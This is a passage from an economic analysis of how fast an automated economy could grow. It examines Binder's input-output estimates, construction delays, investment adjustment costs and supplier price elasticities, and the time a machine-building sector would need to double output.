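The weaker claim still holds that delays slow growth by some factor but leave it far above its present rate. Even 20% a year is more than six times the recent rate. An economy that would grow at 0.60 without delays still grows by 42% a year with a gradual delay averaging two years. So the delay can determine whether growth reaches 30% in an economy that would only just reach it without delays, but not in one as productive as those in Binder's tables.

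### Delays in an economy of many industries

Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* adds delays to the input-output calculation. If a good takes $T$ years to enter service, Binder multiplies the amount each industry needs as capital by roughly $e^{gT}$, where $g$ is the growth rate, to account for the growth forgone during the delay. Faster growth raises this multiplier, which slows growth, so he guesses a growth rate, solves the equations, and repeats with the new rate until it stops changing.

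For simplicity he uses one delay for structures and another for everything else. These are his results with robots and computing at central prices and plants running as in an emergency:

| Equipment delay | Structures: none | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| About 5 weeks | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| 3 months | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
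| 6 months | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

Equipment delays slow growth about as much as equally long delays to structures, because each category makes up roughly half the capital of the fastest-growing economy. The one-good formula approximates these figures well. In the bottom right-hand cell of the table, the two delays average 1.25 years. The formula gives 0.45 for a fixed delay of that length, compared with 0.46 in the table.

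These delays are shorter than construction times because builders spread their spending over the project. If a factory takes six months to build and the builder spends steadily, the first spending takes six months to become working capital, the last takes almost no time, and the average is three months. Binder therefore sets the delay at about half the construction time. The two-year average delay in the formulas above corresponds to projects that take about four years. By this estimate, Erdil and Besiroglu probably assume too long a delay for most factories, which partly makes up for their dismissing its effect.

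Halving is reasonable during construction, and may even slightly overstate the delay. Christiano and Todd cite a 1968 study by Krainer of 25 large projects, most lasting one or two years, in which firms spent less than 5% of the total cost in the first three months. But halving doesn't work for delays after construction ends. If a finished plant needs six months of testing, all the capital in it waits the full six months. Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* adds a separate delay of this kind for 19 industries, including metals, refining, chemicals and semiconductors.

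Binder assumes delays of one month for equipment and six months for structures in his main results. The six-month delay corresponds to a construction time of about a year. With doubled mining costs already included, these delays reduce the growth rate by 16% at emergency use, from 0.70 to 0.59, and by 21% if plants never stop, from 1.20 to 0.95.

Binder later gave each industry its own delay and estimated growth at 0.68, compared with 0.63 for his simpler two-category method (the table in Part 1 has 0.66 for the same delays). Using only two categories therefore changes the estimate little. How fast people could build matters more, because the industry-by-industry version already assumes that automation removes all regulatory waiting and that every project matches the fastest examples so far.

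A long delay also gives a small item more weight than its share of capital suggests. At a growth rate of 0.60, three years of waiting multiplies the capital cost of a good by about six. A good with that delay that makes up 1% of the capital stock by value slows growth as much as an instantly available good that makes up 6%. Binder's figures for all-electric economies, 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and batteries, don't include these delays. Reactors take years longer to build than solar farms, so solar might well allow faster growth once delays are included.

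### How long construction takes

The evidence is best for factories. Koeva Brooks (2000), in *The Facts About Time*, collected construction times from newspapers and trade journals and found an average of around two years for new plants in most industries. Bigger projects generally didn't take longer, and construction times didn't change in booms or recessions. An older survey by Mayer, which Christiano and Todd use, gives 22 months from the first drawings to completion. Planning took the first seven months and construction the other 15, so the money was spent an average of seven or eight months before completion.

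Chip plants are among the most complicated factories, yet they don't take much longer to build. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey 2021) covers 635 plants built on new sites that started production between 1990 and 2020. They took an average of 682 days, or just under 1.9 years, from the start of construction to the start of production. Regional averages ranged from 584 days in Japan to 781 in Southeast Asia. These figures exclude the time spent on permits and other preparations.

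Construction times can also get worse. In the same data, the United States average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, even though companies built fewer than half as many plants. China built 95 plants in the 2010s, compared with 14 in the 1990s, and took 675 days on average, less than in the 2000s. The largest Chinese plants were no slower, at 655 days. Building many large plants at once evidently didn't slow Chinese builders down, though 95 plants in a decade is far less construction than an economy doubling every year or two would need.

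Binder's fastest example is Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, which took 168 days to build, with an average delay between spending and working capital of under three months. He expects robot crews working around the clock to finish most structures in three to six months, which assumes that today's exceptional speed becomes normal. The Shanghai factory is a rather favourable case to generalise from, because it had a cleared site and a city government eager to have it.

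At the other extreme, some projects take a decade. In *K Wasn't Built in a Day*, Fernandes and Rigato (2025) studied individual projects in India and found that large ones, including steel plants, canals and airport terminals, take a median of two and a half years and an average of three and a half. One in ten takes ten years or more. High-voltage power lines in the United States can also take a decade.

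Individual machines are quicker to make than their delivery times suggest. A large power transformer takes about three months to manufacture, according to figures Binder collected, but the order backlog is several years long. A ship's hull takes about a year and an airliner's airframe nine to twelve months. Most manufactured goods spend one to three weeks in production, and the most advanced chips about 90 days.

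### Which delays automation could shorten

Planning is the part of the delay that AI could shorten most directly, since it is largely office work. Christiano and Todd found that planning time matters more than construction time in business cycles, because it prevents firms from changing their investment quickly. But when growth is steady, even if it is fast, planning matters least. It uses few resources, so a firm that expects to expand can design its next plant while its money is still invested elsewhere. Planning holds up the whole process only when growth speeds up unexpectedly, as it would at the start of automation.

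Permits work in much the same way, as long as applicants can look ahead. Permitting a large American chip plant can take 12 to 18 months, according to *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. In an economy growing at 0.50 per year, firms facing an 18-month wait would have to apply for about twice as much construction as they could currently afford, which is awkward but possible. However, the number of applications regulators had to handle would double about every 17 months. Binder leaves this out by assuming that regulatory time vanishes.

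Queues are harder to classify. Binder leaves them out of his delays because a backlog of orders reflects how many customers are waiting, not how long the work takes. This is right for steady growth, since a customer who orders a transformer three years early hasn't yet used up any steel, and the queue needn't get longer if transformer factories grow as fast as everything else.

A late transformer or power line matters more when the rest of the plant is finished and has to stand idle. Spending on a two-year construction project has an average delay of about one year. If the plant then waits another year for electricity, the average delay doubles to two years, and an economy that would grow at 0.60 without delays grows at 0.32 instead of 0.40. Owners could avoid some of this idle time by putting off construction until they know when the power will come, but a scheduling mistake would be very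 expensive at such growth rates.

Automation would make the most difference to physical construction. A crew that works 40 hours a week leaves a site idle for three-quarters of the time. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* reports figures from the engineering company Exyte, which says a chip plant takes 19 months to build in Taiwan and 38 in the United States. Exyte attributes the gap to American permits and to American builders not working around the clock. These figures are roughly consistent with VerWey's average of 918 days for American plants in the 2010s, which is 30 months, not counting permits. Human crews already build at the Taiwanese pace, so robots would not need to work faster than people to halve the American construction time. If the average delay fell from a year to three months, the economy in the last example would grow at 0.53 instead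 of 0.40.

Some steps would still take as long as they do now. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, an essay by an engineer at one of Samsung's American chip plants, lists several. Concrete often needs about a month to reach full strength. New equipment has to run for weeks or months before slow-developing faults appear. A batch of chips can take months to pass through a plant. Companies making the most advanced chips have historically needed one or two years of trial production to reduce defects to an acceptable level, because thousands of steps interact in ways nobody can fully simulate. AI could analyse each batch faster and learn more from it, but it would still have to wait for the batch to be made.

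For most capital these limits are low. An average delay of one month would reduce the growth rate only from 0.60, its value without the delay, to 0.57. Chips are the worst case. Their trial production can take a year or two, which is a serious delay because the whole plant has already been built by then. But trial production this long is needed mainly for new chip designs and processes. Copying a plant that already works would presumably require less of it, though always some.

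The engineer forecasts much slower growth than this. If AI could do all digital office work at ten times human speed, production capacity for advanced chips would grow by 17% to 18% a year over the next two or three years instead of 14%, and capable humanoid robots would hardly change the figure. The engineer calls the estimate a guess. Delays alone can't explain it, because a fixed delay would have to average more than seven years to slow an economy with an undelayed rate of 0.60 to 18% a year.

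Most of the forecast depends on the supply of the lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Assembling one takes four or five months, or seven to nine including installation at the customer's plant, while customers wait 12 to 18 months for delivery. Some of the difference is the time specialist suppliers need to grind mirrors and make other parts. But the assembly time would not prevent ASML from doubling its output if it and its suppliers had twice as many workshops. How fast they could add workshops depends on what rapid expansion costs.

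## Why investing faster costs more, and by how much

ASML and its suppliers would probably pay more per workshop if they doubled their number of workshops in one year rather than five. If this extra cost, called an adjustment cost, rises steeply with the speed of investment, an economy could grow slowly even with ample savings and quick builders.

### From managers to a formula

Early theories of capital could explain how many machines a firm wants but not how fast it buys them. If machines have a fixed price and can be installed instantly, a firm buys all it wants at once and then stops investing. HET Website's *Marginal Adjustment Costs and Tobin's q* traces this problem to Knut Wicksell in 1898 and credits Friedrich Hayek, Abba Lerner and Trygve Haavelmo with identifying it precisely.

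Edith Penrose's *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959) offered one reason why firms don't expand instantly. Managers have to plan any expansion, and new managers are of limited use until they have worked alongside the existing ones. The managers a firm already has therefore limit how fast it can grow, however much money it can raise. Robert Eisner and Robert Strotz (1963) expressed the idea mathematically by adding a cost that rises with the firm's speed of expansion. Robert Lucas (1967) related this cost to the firm's size, so that a firm with ten plants pays the same premium per plant to add one as a firm with a hundred does to add ten.

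The most common version is quadratic. If a firm with capital K adds I units of new capital in a year, it pays

$$\text{total cost} = I + \frac{a}{2}\,\frac{I^2}{K}$$

The first term is the normal price of the capital and the second is the adjustment cost. The average premium is (a/2)(I/K), but the last unit costs 1 + a·I/K, so its premium is twice the average. Economists use a quadratic mostly because it is easy to work with, though it has some empirical support. Holt, Modigliani, Muth and Simon (1960) found that quadratics approximated the costs of hiring, layoffs, overtime and machine set-up in the factories they studied.

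The parameter a is measured in years, because I/K is a rate per year and the premium has no unit. When a firm invests fast enough to match its whole existing stock in a years, the last unit of capital costs twice the normal price. This happens when annual investment reaches 50% of the stock if a is 2 years, or 10% if a is 10 years.

The formula also connects investment to the stock market. A firm should keep investing until the last unit costs as much as it is worth once installed. James Tobin (1969) argued that investment depends on the ratio of the market value of installed capital to its replacement cost, now known as Tobin's q. With quadratic costs, the relation is

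$$q = 1 + a\,\frac{I}{K}$$

Strictly, this q is the value of one more unit of capital, which nobody observes. From share prices, economists can calculate only the average value of all the units a firm has. Hayashi (1982), in *Tobin's Marginal q and Average q*, proved that the two are equal if the firm takes prices as given and if doubling its capital, labour and investment doubles both its output and its adjustment costs. Economists could then use published data to estimate a, because a graph of investment rates against q should have a slope of 1/a.

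### How the size of a changes growth

Suppose 5% of the capital stock wears out each year and the stock grows at a continuous rate of 30% a year. Gross investment each year is then 35% of the stock. The average premium is 35% if a is 2 years and 175% if a is 10 years. At a 175% premium, a machine with a list price of $100,000 costs $275,000 to get working.

To find the effect on growth, let σ be the resources available for investment each year, as a fraction of the capital stock. In the earlier notation this is sA. Setting the total cost equal to these resources and solving for I/K gives

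$$g = \frac{\sqrt{1+2a\sigma}-1}{a} - \delta$$

If the resources equal half the capital stock, the growth rate is 0.45 without adjustment costs, 0.32 when a is 2 years and 0.18 when a is 10 years. Compounded over a year, these rates amount to 57%, 37% and 20%. Growth stays above 30% a year as long as a is less than about 3.8 years.

The next table gives continuous growth rates for other cases, again with 5% depreciation. The threshold for explosive growth is 0.26.

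| Growth rate without adjustment costs | a = 1 year | a = 2 | a = 5 | a = 10 | a = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.23 |

If a were 20 years, none of these economies would reach the threshold. More productive capital would help little, because when a is large, gross investment grows roughly with the square root of the resources put into it. If a is 10 years, raising the growth rate an economy would have without adjustment costs from 0.45 to 1.00 lifts its actual growth rate only from 0.18 to 0.32.

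These figures may overstate the loss somewhat. Rich countries already invest about 8% of their capital stock each year, and the measured price of capital probably includes some of the cost of installing equipment at that pace. If the premium starts only above 8%, the economy with resources equal to half its capital stock grows at 35% a year when a is 2 and 24% when a is 10. Both rates are higher than the earlier estimates, but the second is still below 30%.

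On the other hand, the table leaves out construction delays. With an a of 2 years, a fixed one-year delay would reduce growth in the third row from 0.40 to 0.29. But including both the delay and the adjustment costs in full may count part of the delay twice. In annual data, a firm waiting for its machines looks much like one investing slowly to avoid a premium, so estimates of a probably already include some of the delay.

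### Costs that last and costs that fade

In the quadratic formula, the premium depends on investment relative to the capital stock. An economy growing at 0.30 pays it every year for as long as it grows that fast, so growth is permanently lower. Many models of business cycles use a different cost, which depends on how much investment changes from one quarter to the next. Christiano, Eichenbaum and Evans (2005) introduced it in a widely copied model of American monetary policy, because investment responds to an interest-rate cut gradually and peaks more than a year later. For moderate changes, the share of investment that firms lose is about

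$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\left(\frac{I_t}{I_{t-1}}-1\right)^2$$

where t counts quarters, and they estimated κ at about 2.5. Raising investment by a fifth every quarter would double it within a year, and the formula puts the loss at 5% of the money spent. Once investment was growing steadily at 30% a year, or 6.8% a quarter, the loss would be about 0.6%. It would be zero if firms came to treat that growth as normal. Costs of this kind can slow the start of an expansion but would barely affect its eventual speed. They may also be smaller than the model implies, since estimates for 18 American manufacturing industries between 1949 and 2000 are mostly positive but small.

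When a factory stops its line to fit new machines, the lost output benefits nobody, but when suppliers raise their prices, part of the buyer's extra cost becomes the suppliers' profit. Suppose suppliers face quadratic costs with a = 2 and charge every customer the cost of the last unit they make. At a growth rate of 0.30, buyers would pay 70% more than the normal price. Half of that increase would cover extra labour and materials, and the other half would be profit that the suppliers' owners could reinvest. A firm-level estimate that counts the whole 70% as waste therefore overstates the loss to the economy.

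Supplier premiums, like queues, should shrink once suppliers expand as fast as demand. Prices then only have to stay high enough to make further expansion worthwhile.

### Estimates from share prices

The first regressions of investment on q gave enormous estimates of adjustment costs. Lawrence Summers (1981) found that total American corporate investment hardly moved with q, which implied an a of about 32 years. Hayashi also got a value above 20. These figures are hard to believe because, with an a of 20 and annual investment at 8% of the capital stock, firms would spend, on average, an extra 80% of the price of new capital to put it into service.

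Poor measurement of q is the most likely explanation. Share prices reflect patents, brands, market power and investors' moods as well as the value of machines. *Speculative-Growth and the AI “Bubble”* (Caballero, 2026) cites an estimate that AI-related companies have gained roughly 19 trillion dollars in market value since ChatGPT's release. Nobody knows how much of that gain reflects the value of adding another data centre. If half the variation in measured q is noise unrelated to investment, the estimated slope is half the true slope, and the estimate of a is twice the true value.

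Erickson and Whited (2000), in *Measurement Error and the Relationship between Investment and q*, used a statistical method that allows for the noise. In earlier regressions, a firm's cash flow seemed to affect its investment even after accounting for q, which the theory doesn't predict. With the correction, that effect disappeared and q explained investment much better. Other refinements also lower a. Gilchrist and Himmelberg (1995) obtained values as low as 3 years for some firms, including those with bond ratings, which can borrow more easily than most. Counting intangible capital, such as know-how and software, reduces standard estimates by a further 35% to 68%.

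Other economists estimated adjustment costs without using share prices. Shapiro (1986), in *The Dynamic Demand for Capital and Labor*, estimated the conditions that a profit-maximising firm's choices must satisfy from one period to the next, and found that capital adjusts rapidly, contrary to the usual view at the time. Robert Hall (2004) used annual data on broad American industries and found adjustment costs close to zero for both capital and labour.

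A further group of studies measures how quickly firms close the gap between the capital they have and the capital they want. According to Roberts (2003), the firm-level results imply that they close 15% to 35% of it each year, and data for the whole American economy give about 25%. If λ is this speed, r the interest rate, and θ the percentage by which profit rises when a firm has 1% more capital, the quadratic model gives approximately

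$$\lambda(\lambda + r) = \frac{(1-\theta)(r+\delta)}{a}$$

With an interest rate of 5%, depreciation of 7% and θ = 0.5, closing 25% of the gap each year corresponds to a = 0.8 years. Closing 15% a year corresponds to a = 2.0 years, and closing 35% to a = 0.4 years. Summers's figure of 32 would mean that firms close only 2.5% of the gap each year, so after a decade a firm that wanted to expand would have closed less than a quarter of it.

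However, the low values come from how investment responds to output. Roberts found that investment responds more slowly to changes in the cost of capital, and needed a different model to account for that. This is a reason to be cautious about applying the low values to full automation, which would change the returns to capital at least as much as the demand for output.

### Evidence from factories

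Individual plants often invest in bursts, even though the quadratic formula makes it cheapest to spread an expansion evenly over time. In a sample of about 7,000 large American manufacturing plants that operated throughout 1972–1988, investment averaged 12% of the capital stock a year. Plants invested almost nothing in 8% of the yearly observations and more than a fifth of their existing capital in 18%. Those bursts made up about half of all investment.

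A fixed cost can explain this pattern. If a plant must close for two weeks whether it installs one machine or ten, the owner will wait and install ten. A firm that expects to resell equipment at a loss will also hesitate before buying. Cooper and Haltiwanger (2006) compared models with these different costs against the plant data in *On the Nature of Capital Adjustment Costs* and found that a mixture of quadratic and other costs fitted best.

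The quadratic part was tiny. In their first estimates, a was 0.04 years in the mixed model and 0.13 when quadratic costs were the only kind. The published values are about 0.05 and 0.46, still less than half a year. They also showed how the older literature could have overestimated a so badly. When they simulated plants whose true a was 0.04 and ran the standard regression of investment on average q, they got an a of 7. The simulated plants' profits rose less than in proportion to their capital, which violates Hayashi's conditions, so average q was a poor guide to the value of another machine.

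In the same simulations, the lumps at individual plants mostly averaged out in total investment. A purely quadratic model with an a of 0.13 reproduced 93% of the fluctuations in the total, while one with an a of 2 reproduced only 22%. Winberry (2021), in *Lumpy Investment, Business Cycles*, argues that fixed costs matter for the total because a recession leaves fewer firms close to investing, which weakens the effect of a tax cut. This dispute matters less in an economy growing at 30% a year, where nearly every plant would be investing. If each plant paid a fixed cost of 4% of its capital every year, about the published estimate for one burst of investment, growth in the earlier example would fall from 0.45 to 0.41.

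Firms' responses to temporary tax breaks also show how fast the cost of investing rises. In 2002 the United States let firms deduct 30% of the cost of certain equipment immediately instead of over many years. A firm that buys a machine to last 20 years hardly cares whether it buys this year or next, so a temporary tax break should lead firms to bring purchases forward until the rising cost of investing cancels the saving. From the size of the response, House and Shapiro, in *Temporary Investment Tax Incentives*, estimated that investment rises 6% to 14% for each 1% increase in what firms will pay. For firms that normally invest 10% of their capital a year, this corresponds to an a of about 0.8 to 2 years in the quadratic formula.

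Zwick and Mahon (2017) studied later versions of the same tax break using the tax returns of more than 120,000 American firms, many of them small and private. Their elasticity of about 7 implies, by the same conversion, that a is roughly 1.6 years.

The better estimates lie between almost zero and about 3 years. An a of 2 seems a sensible, slightly cautious value for ordinary firms today. The early estimates of 20 or more would rule out explosive growth, but they are probably too high because they rely on share prices to measure the value of new machines.

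### What suppliers charge

Estimates from individual firms can miss the rise in equipment prices that occurs when all firms expand together, because one firm's orders are too small to affect those prices. Austan Goolsbee (1998) looked for this effect in American equipment prices between 1962 and 1988, when Congress repeatedly changed the tax credit for investment. He estimated that a 10% credit raised equipment prices by 3.5% to 7%, so much of the subsidy went to equipment makers. The implied supply elasticity was about 1, meaning that a 1% rise in price increased the supply of equipment by only about 1%.

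Whelan (2000), in *Tax Incentives, Supply Shocks and Equipment Prices*, disputed the result. Tax credits tended to coincide with changes in equipment makers' costs, and once Whelan controlled for those costs, the relationship between tax incentives and prices disappeared.

*Estimating Machinery Supply Elasticities Using Output Price Booms* (Edgerton, 2011) used a clearer source of demand. In the 2000s the prices of houses, farm products and oil soared for reasons that had little to do with machinery makers, and builders, farmers and drillers wanted more equipment. The figures below are changes during each boom relative to earlier trends.

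| Machinery | Change in quantity | Change in price | Estimated supply elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction, 2002–2006 | +44% | about +5% | at least 10 |
| Farming, 2002–2008 | +40% | +8% | about 3 |
| Mining and oilfields, 2001–2008 | +75% | about +15% | about 5 |

Weighting the industries by their share of investment gives an elasticity of about 5. To grow 30% a year, an economy that now invests 8% of its capital stock a year would have to invest 35%, or 4.4 times as much. If the elasticity stayed at 5 over that range, capital goods would cost about 34% more. The increase would be 64% with Edgerton's value for farm machinery, and prices would be 4.4 times as high with Goolsbee's elasticity of 1.

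The elasticity of 5 is probably too favourable for this purpose. The booms began when the United States was recovering from the 2001 recession, so manufacturers had idle capacity. Buyers also relied heavily on imports, whose share of American machinery investment had more than tripled since the 1970s. A worldwide boom could not draw on imports in this way. The period Goolsbee studied may be closer to that case because imports were much less important then, even if his estimate is too low.

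All these elasticities describe supply over a few years at most, when machinery makers were largely using the plants they already had. An economy that grew at 30% a year for a decade would have built many new machinery plants, so the price increase would apply mainly to the early years. Supplier prices are therefore a better reason to expect a slow start than permanently slow growth.

### Whether the estimates hold at 30% growth

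Nearly all this evidence comes from firms and industries growing by a few per cent a year. Economists can measure the slope of the cost curve at those growth rates, but the quadratic formula also assumes that the premium keeps rising in a straight line as investment speeds up, which may be wrong. The table below compares adjustment costs that rise with different powers of investment, with an exponent of 2 for the quadratic case. I/K is 0.10 in normal times, and at that rate the last unit carries a premium of 20% in every row, so the curves would be hard to tell apart using data on ordinary firms. The final column assumes, as before, that resources for investment equal half the capital stock.

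| Exponent | Average premium when growth is 0.30 | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 25% | 0.35 |
| 2 | 35% | 0.32 |
| 3 | 82% | 0.26 |
| 4 | 214% | 0.21 |

So the exponent can matter as much as a. With an exponent of 3, the economy grows at just under 30% a year, even though a is as low as most modern estimates suggest. Modellers have no agreed way to choose the exponent, and they assume different values. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation of AI and economic growth, uses 2 for ordinary capital and 4 for computing hardware, whose supply chain is harder to expand.

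In Caballero's model of the current AI boom, investment rises with the logarithm of q. This is almost the same as the quadratic formula when investment is small, but the two diverge quickly as investment rises. With a cost parameter equivalent to an a of 10 years, a growth rate of 0.30 requires a q of 4.5 under the quadratic formula and 33 under the logarithmic one. Caballero argues that high share prices can finance a rapid build-up of capital that then justifies those prices. This works only if adjustment costs are high enough for market values to rise above replacement cost but low enough for capital to grow quickly in response.

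Some plants do invest at very high rates, though. Almost a fifth of the plant-years in the American manufacturing data had investment above 20% of existing capital, which would be strange if costs rose with the fourth power. Plant managers evidently find it cheaper to expand a lot at once than to spread the work out. This is decent evidence against steeply rising costs for a single plant expanding while its neighbours do not. It provides little evidence about what happens when every plant expands in the same year, because the plants in the data could use engineers, installers and delivery slots that others didn't need. Many firm-level regressions also remove effects common to all firms in a given year, which removes most of the evidence on general shortages.

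Automation would change these costs. The clearest case is Penrose's limit, which depends on new managers needing months or years beside experienced ones. A firm could copy an AI manager that already knew its plants as many times as it had computers to run the copies. It could likewise copy AIs that had already learned to install or operate its machines, instead of training new technicians and operators. Automation would also remove the hiring, layoff and overtime costs that Holt and his colleagues fitted with quadratics, because those costs come from employing people, but machine set-up costs would remain.

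Because a is a length of time, it should also fall if the work that causes it is done faster. If robots did the planning, fitting and testing around the clock instead of 40 hours a week, at no greater cost per task, an a of 2 years could fall to six months, and growth in the example would rise from 0.32 to 0.40. With an initial a of 10, it would rise from 0.18 to 0.30. These gains are the most that longer hours alone could achieve, since some of the work already runs in shifts and some of the cost is not for labour.

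It is unknown how much of today's adjustment cost is due to humans. If automation removed half of the cost, this would change whether growth is explosive only if a is now between about 4 and 8 years, and most modern estimates are already below that range. Halving an a of 2 would raise growth from 0.32 to 0.36, but growth was already above the explosive threshold. Halving an a of 10 would raise growth to 0.24, which is still below the threshold.

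Other costs could rise. Stopping a plant for a week to install equipment loses a week of output, and that loss is larger when capital is more productive. At the current US ratio of output to capital, 0.29 a year, a week's output is worth about 0.6% of the plant's value. If automated plants produced output equal to their own value every year, a week's output would be worth 1.9% of the plant's value. Fast growth would also mean relying on newly built suppliers, whose products might fail more often until someone found the faults.

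Adjustment costs inside firms look too small to prevent explosive growth in an economy as productive as those in Binder's tables. When a is 2, they reduce a growth rate of 0.60 to 0.40, or 49% a year. They could easily prevent explosive growth in an economy that would only just reach 30% without them, and steeply curved costs could prevent it in more cases. The firms that make capital goods are a greater source of uncertainty, because they are a small part of today's economy and would have to expand several times over before other firms could expand.

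## Turning an economy of consumer goods into one that builds machines

Construction, machinery, vehicles, electronics and the two metal industries produce about 10% of American output today. In the fastest-growing economy in Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, they produce 62%. A country can't invest more than these industries and their foreign counterparts supply, however much its people save, but models with a single good leave out this limit.

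### A machine industry that must first build itself

Suppose an economy has 100 machines, of which 16 make machines and 84 make consumer goods. Each of the 16 makes half a machine a year, and 5% of all machines wear out each year. The economy therefore builds eight machines a year, five of which replace worn-out ones, so the stock grows by 3% a year, about as fast as the world economy does now.

Automation then removes the shortage of workers, so more machines are worth having. People keep their consumption exactly where it is and put every spare machine into making machines. If M is the number of machines that make machines, then

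$$\frac{dM}{dt} = 0.45M - 4.2$$

Here 0.45 is what each of these machines produces in a year, less its own wear, and 4.2 is the number of replacements that the consumer goods industry needs each year. Starting from 16, the solution is

$$M(t) = 9.33 + 6.67\,e^{0.45t}$$

The total capital stock grows by only 4% in the first year and 6% in the second. It takes 6.2 years to double, another 2.3 years to double again, and 1.9 years to double a third time. Annual growth doesn't pass 30% until the eighth year, although the economy is approaching a growth rate of 57% a year (0.45 with continuous compounding).

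Extra saving speeds up growth less than a single-good model implies. If people stopped consuming, the capital stock in a single-good economy with these numbers would double in 1.5 years, because all 100 machines could make machines. In the two-sector economy, the 84 machines that make consumer goods would stand idle, and the stock would still take 4.7 years to double.

Binder uses a formula for a similar start. Investors set up a fully automated industrial sector, reinvest everything it produces, and also give it a fraction f of the old economy's output each year. If the new sector can grow at a rate g, and capital is worth k years of output, total output doubles after

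$$t = \frac{1}{g}\,\ln\!\left(1+\frac{gk}{f}\right)$$

American investment in buildings, equipment and housing is about 13% of output. Binder treats this as a rough upper limit on f, since robot factories don't need the consumer goods and services that make up most of the rest. With f at 13%, g at 0.60 and k at 3, the doubling takes 4.5 years. Halving f adds only about a year, and even with f at 0.1% the doubling takes 12.5 years. The speed at which the new sector can copy itself matters much more than the size of the initial investment.

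### The planner's problem

Binder also modelled the transition industry by industry, in Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He combined the 398 American industries of Part 1 into 71, because the full tables made the calculation too slow. The coarser tables lower the long-run maximum growth rate from 0.79 to 0.71 when plants run as they would in an emergency.

In the model, a planner decides at every moment how much of each industry's capacity to use and how much to add. The planner can leave a factory idle but can't run it beyond its capacity. The supply of each good has to cover what other industries use up, what households consume, the replacement of worn-out capital, and any new capital. Households keep consuming today's amount of each type of good. Net exports also stay fixed, so the country has to make all its additional capital itself. A computer searches for the plan that produces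 the largest possible final economy, with industries in the proportions that allow the fastest growth.

Choosing this goal over another, such as producing electricity or shoes, hardly affects the early years of the plan. This follows from the turnpike theorem, which goes back to work by Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow in 1958. A driver on a long journey will go out of the way to reach the motorway, or turnpike, and leaves it only near the destination. Likewise, the best long-term plan moves the economy quickly to its fastest-growing mix of industries, keeps it there for most of the period, and turns towards the final goal only at the end.

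In the two-sector economy, a planner who wanted as many consumer goods as possible in year 20 would put every spare machine into machine-making until year 18, because until then each one still has time to make at least one more machine. A planner who wanted as many machines as possible would do the same for those 18 years.

### How long the doublings take

The industries in such an economy grow at very different speeds, so it has no single doubling date. Machinery and primary metals double within months because they start out far smaller than fast growth requires and the planner expands them first. Construction takes somewhat longer. Utilities are the slowest of the industries that matter for growth, because they are already large, which leaves the planner less to gain by redirecting resources to them, and because power plants need a lot of capital. Binder uses the output of utilities to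 measure the whole economy because every industry needs energy.

The table shows how many years after full automation it takes for energy output to reach two, four and eight times its starting level, assuming new capital enters service immediately.

| Scenario | Twice | Four times | Eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, plants used as in 2017 | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Robots and computing at central prices, plants used as in 2017 | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
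| Robots and computing at central prices, emergency use | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

In the bottom row, the second doubling takes 1.4 years and the third takes 1.1, close to the one year a doubling takes at the economy's maximum growth rate. By then the economy has largely finished changing its mix of industries.

Paying for robots and computing adds only about two months to the first doubling. Emergency use of plants shortens it by almost two years, because longer hours immediately raise the output of the few existing machinery and metal plants. Some of the gain may also come from existing power plants, which run at about 73% of capacity in Binder's data. This is less certain because utilities keep spare plants for peak demand.

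Scrapping or converting old capital hardly helps. The United States has roughly 50 trillion dollars of fixed assets, much of it in housing, shops, offices and hospitals that a machine-building economy would need fewer of. When Binder let the planner demolish capital and reuse its components, the first doubling came at most a few months sooner, even if an unrealistically high share of the components was recovered. The gain is small because most capital still produces things people want, and housing is of little use for making steel. Postponing purchases of cars, furniture and other durable goods made a negligible difference, because they account for less than 2% of consumption in his data.

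If plants run as they would in an emergency, the number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. Binder compares this with an Epoch AI estimate that factories could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoid robots a year by 2030 if demand surged. Both are forecasts with little current production to support them. Even 5 million a year is roughly 60 to 110 times the rate of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026. But robots are a small part of the capital the economy needs, and a late start in making them would probably delay the expansion more than slow it.

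### Delays cost more during the transition

Construction delays lengthen the first doubling by much more than their own length. These are Binder's results for emergency use, with consumption held at today's level:

| Average delay for all capital | First doubling | Second doubling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 years | 1.4 years |
| Half a year | 4.1 years | 1.9 years |
| One year | 5.6 years | 2.2 years |

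A one-year investment delay adds more than three years to the first doubling because the expansion has to happen in rounds, and each round can start only after the previous one is finished. Machinery makers first build plants for themselves, then equip builders and steelworks, which then build power stations. The model slightly exaggerates the effect of the delay because it assumes that no projects are under way at the start. In a real economy, plants begun earlier would continue to open during the first months.

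With roughly the delays Binder assumed in Part 1, the first doubling takes about four years. When he also lets consumers have some of the growing output, he gets roughly four to five years for the most plausible combinations of delay and saving.

Doubling in four to five years means averaging 15% to 19% a year, which is slower than explosive growth. In Binder's case with a half-year delay and half of output invested, the first doubling takes 4.3 years, an average of 17% a year, and the second takes 2.3 years, an average of 35%. So even without unusual obstacles, an economy that can eventually grow much faster than 30% a year may spend its first four years or more below that rate.

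### What 71 averages conceal

The official statistics put electrical equipment and household appliances in one of the 71 groups, so in the model a dishwasher factory counts as capacity for making transformers. Another group includes both lithography machines and combine harvesters. The United States imports its most advanced lithography machines from ASML, but the model holds trade fixed, so American industry would have to supply any additional ones. In effect, the model assumes firms could build them as readily as average machinery.

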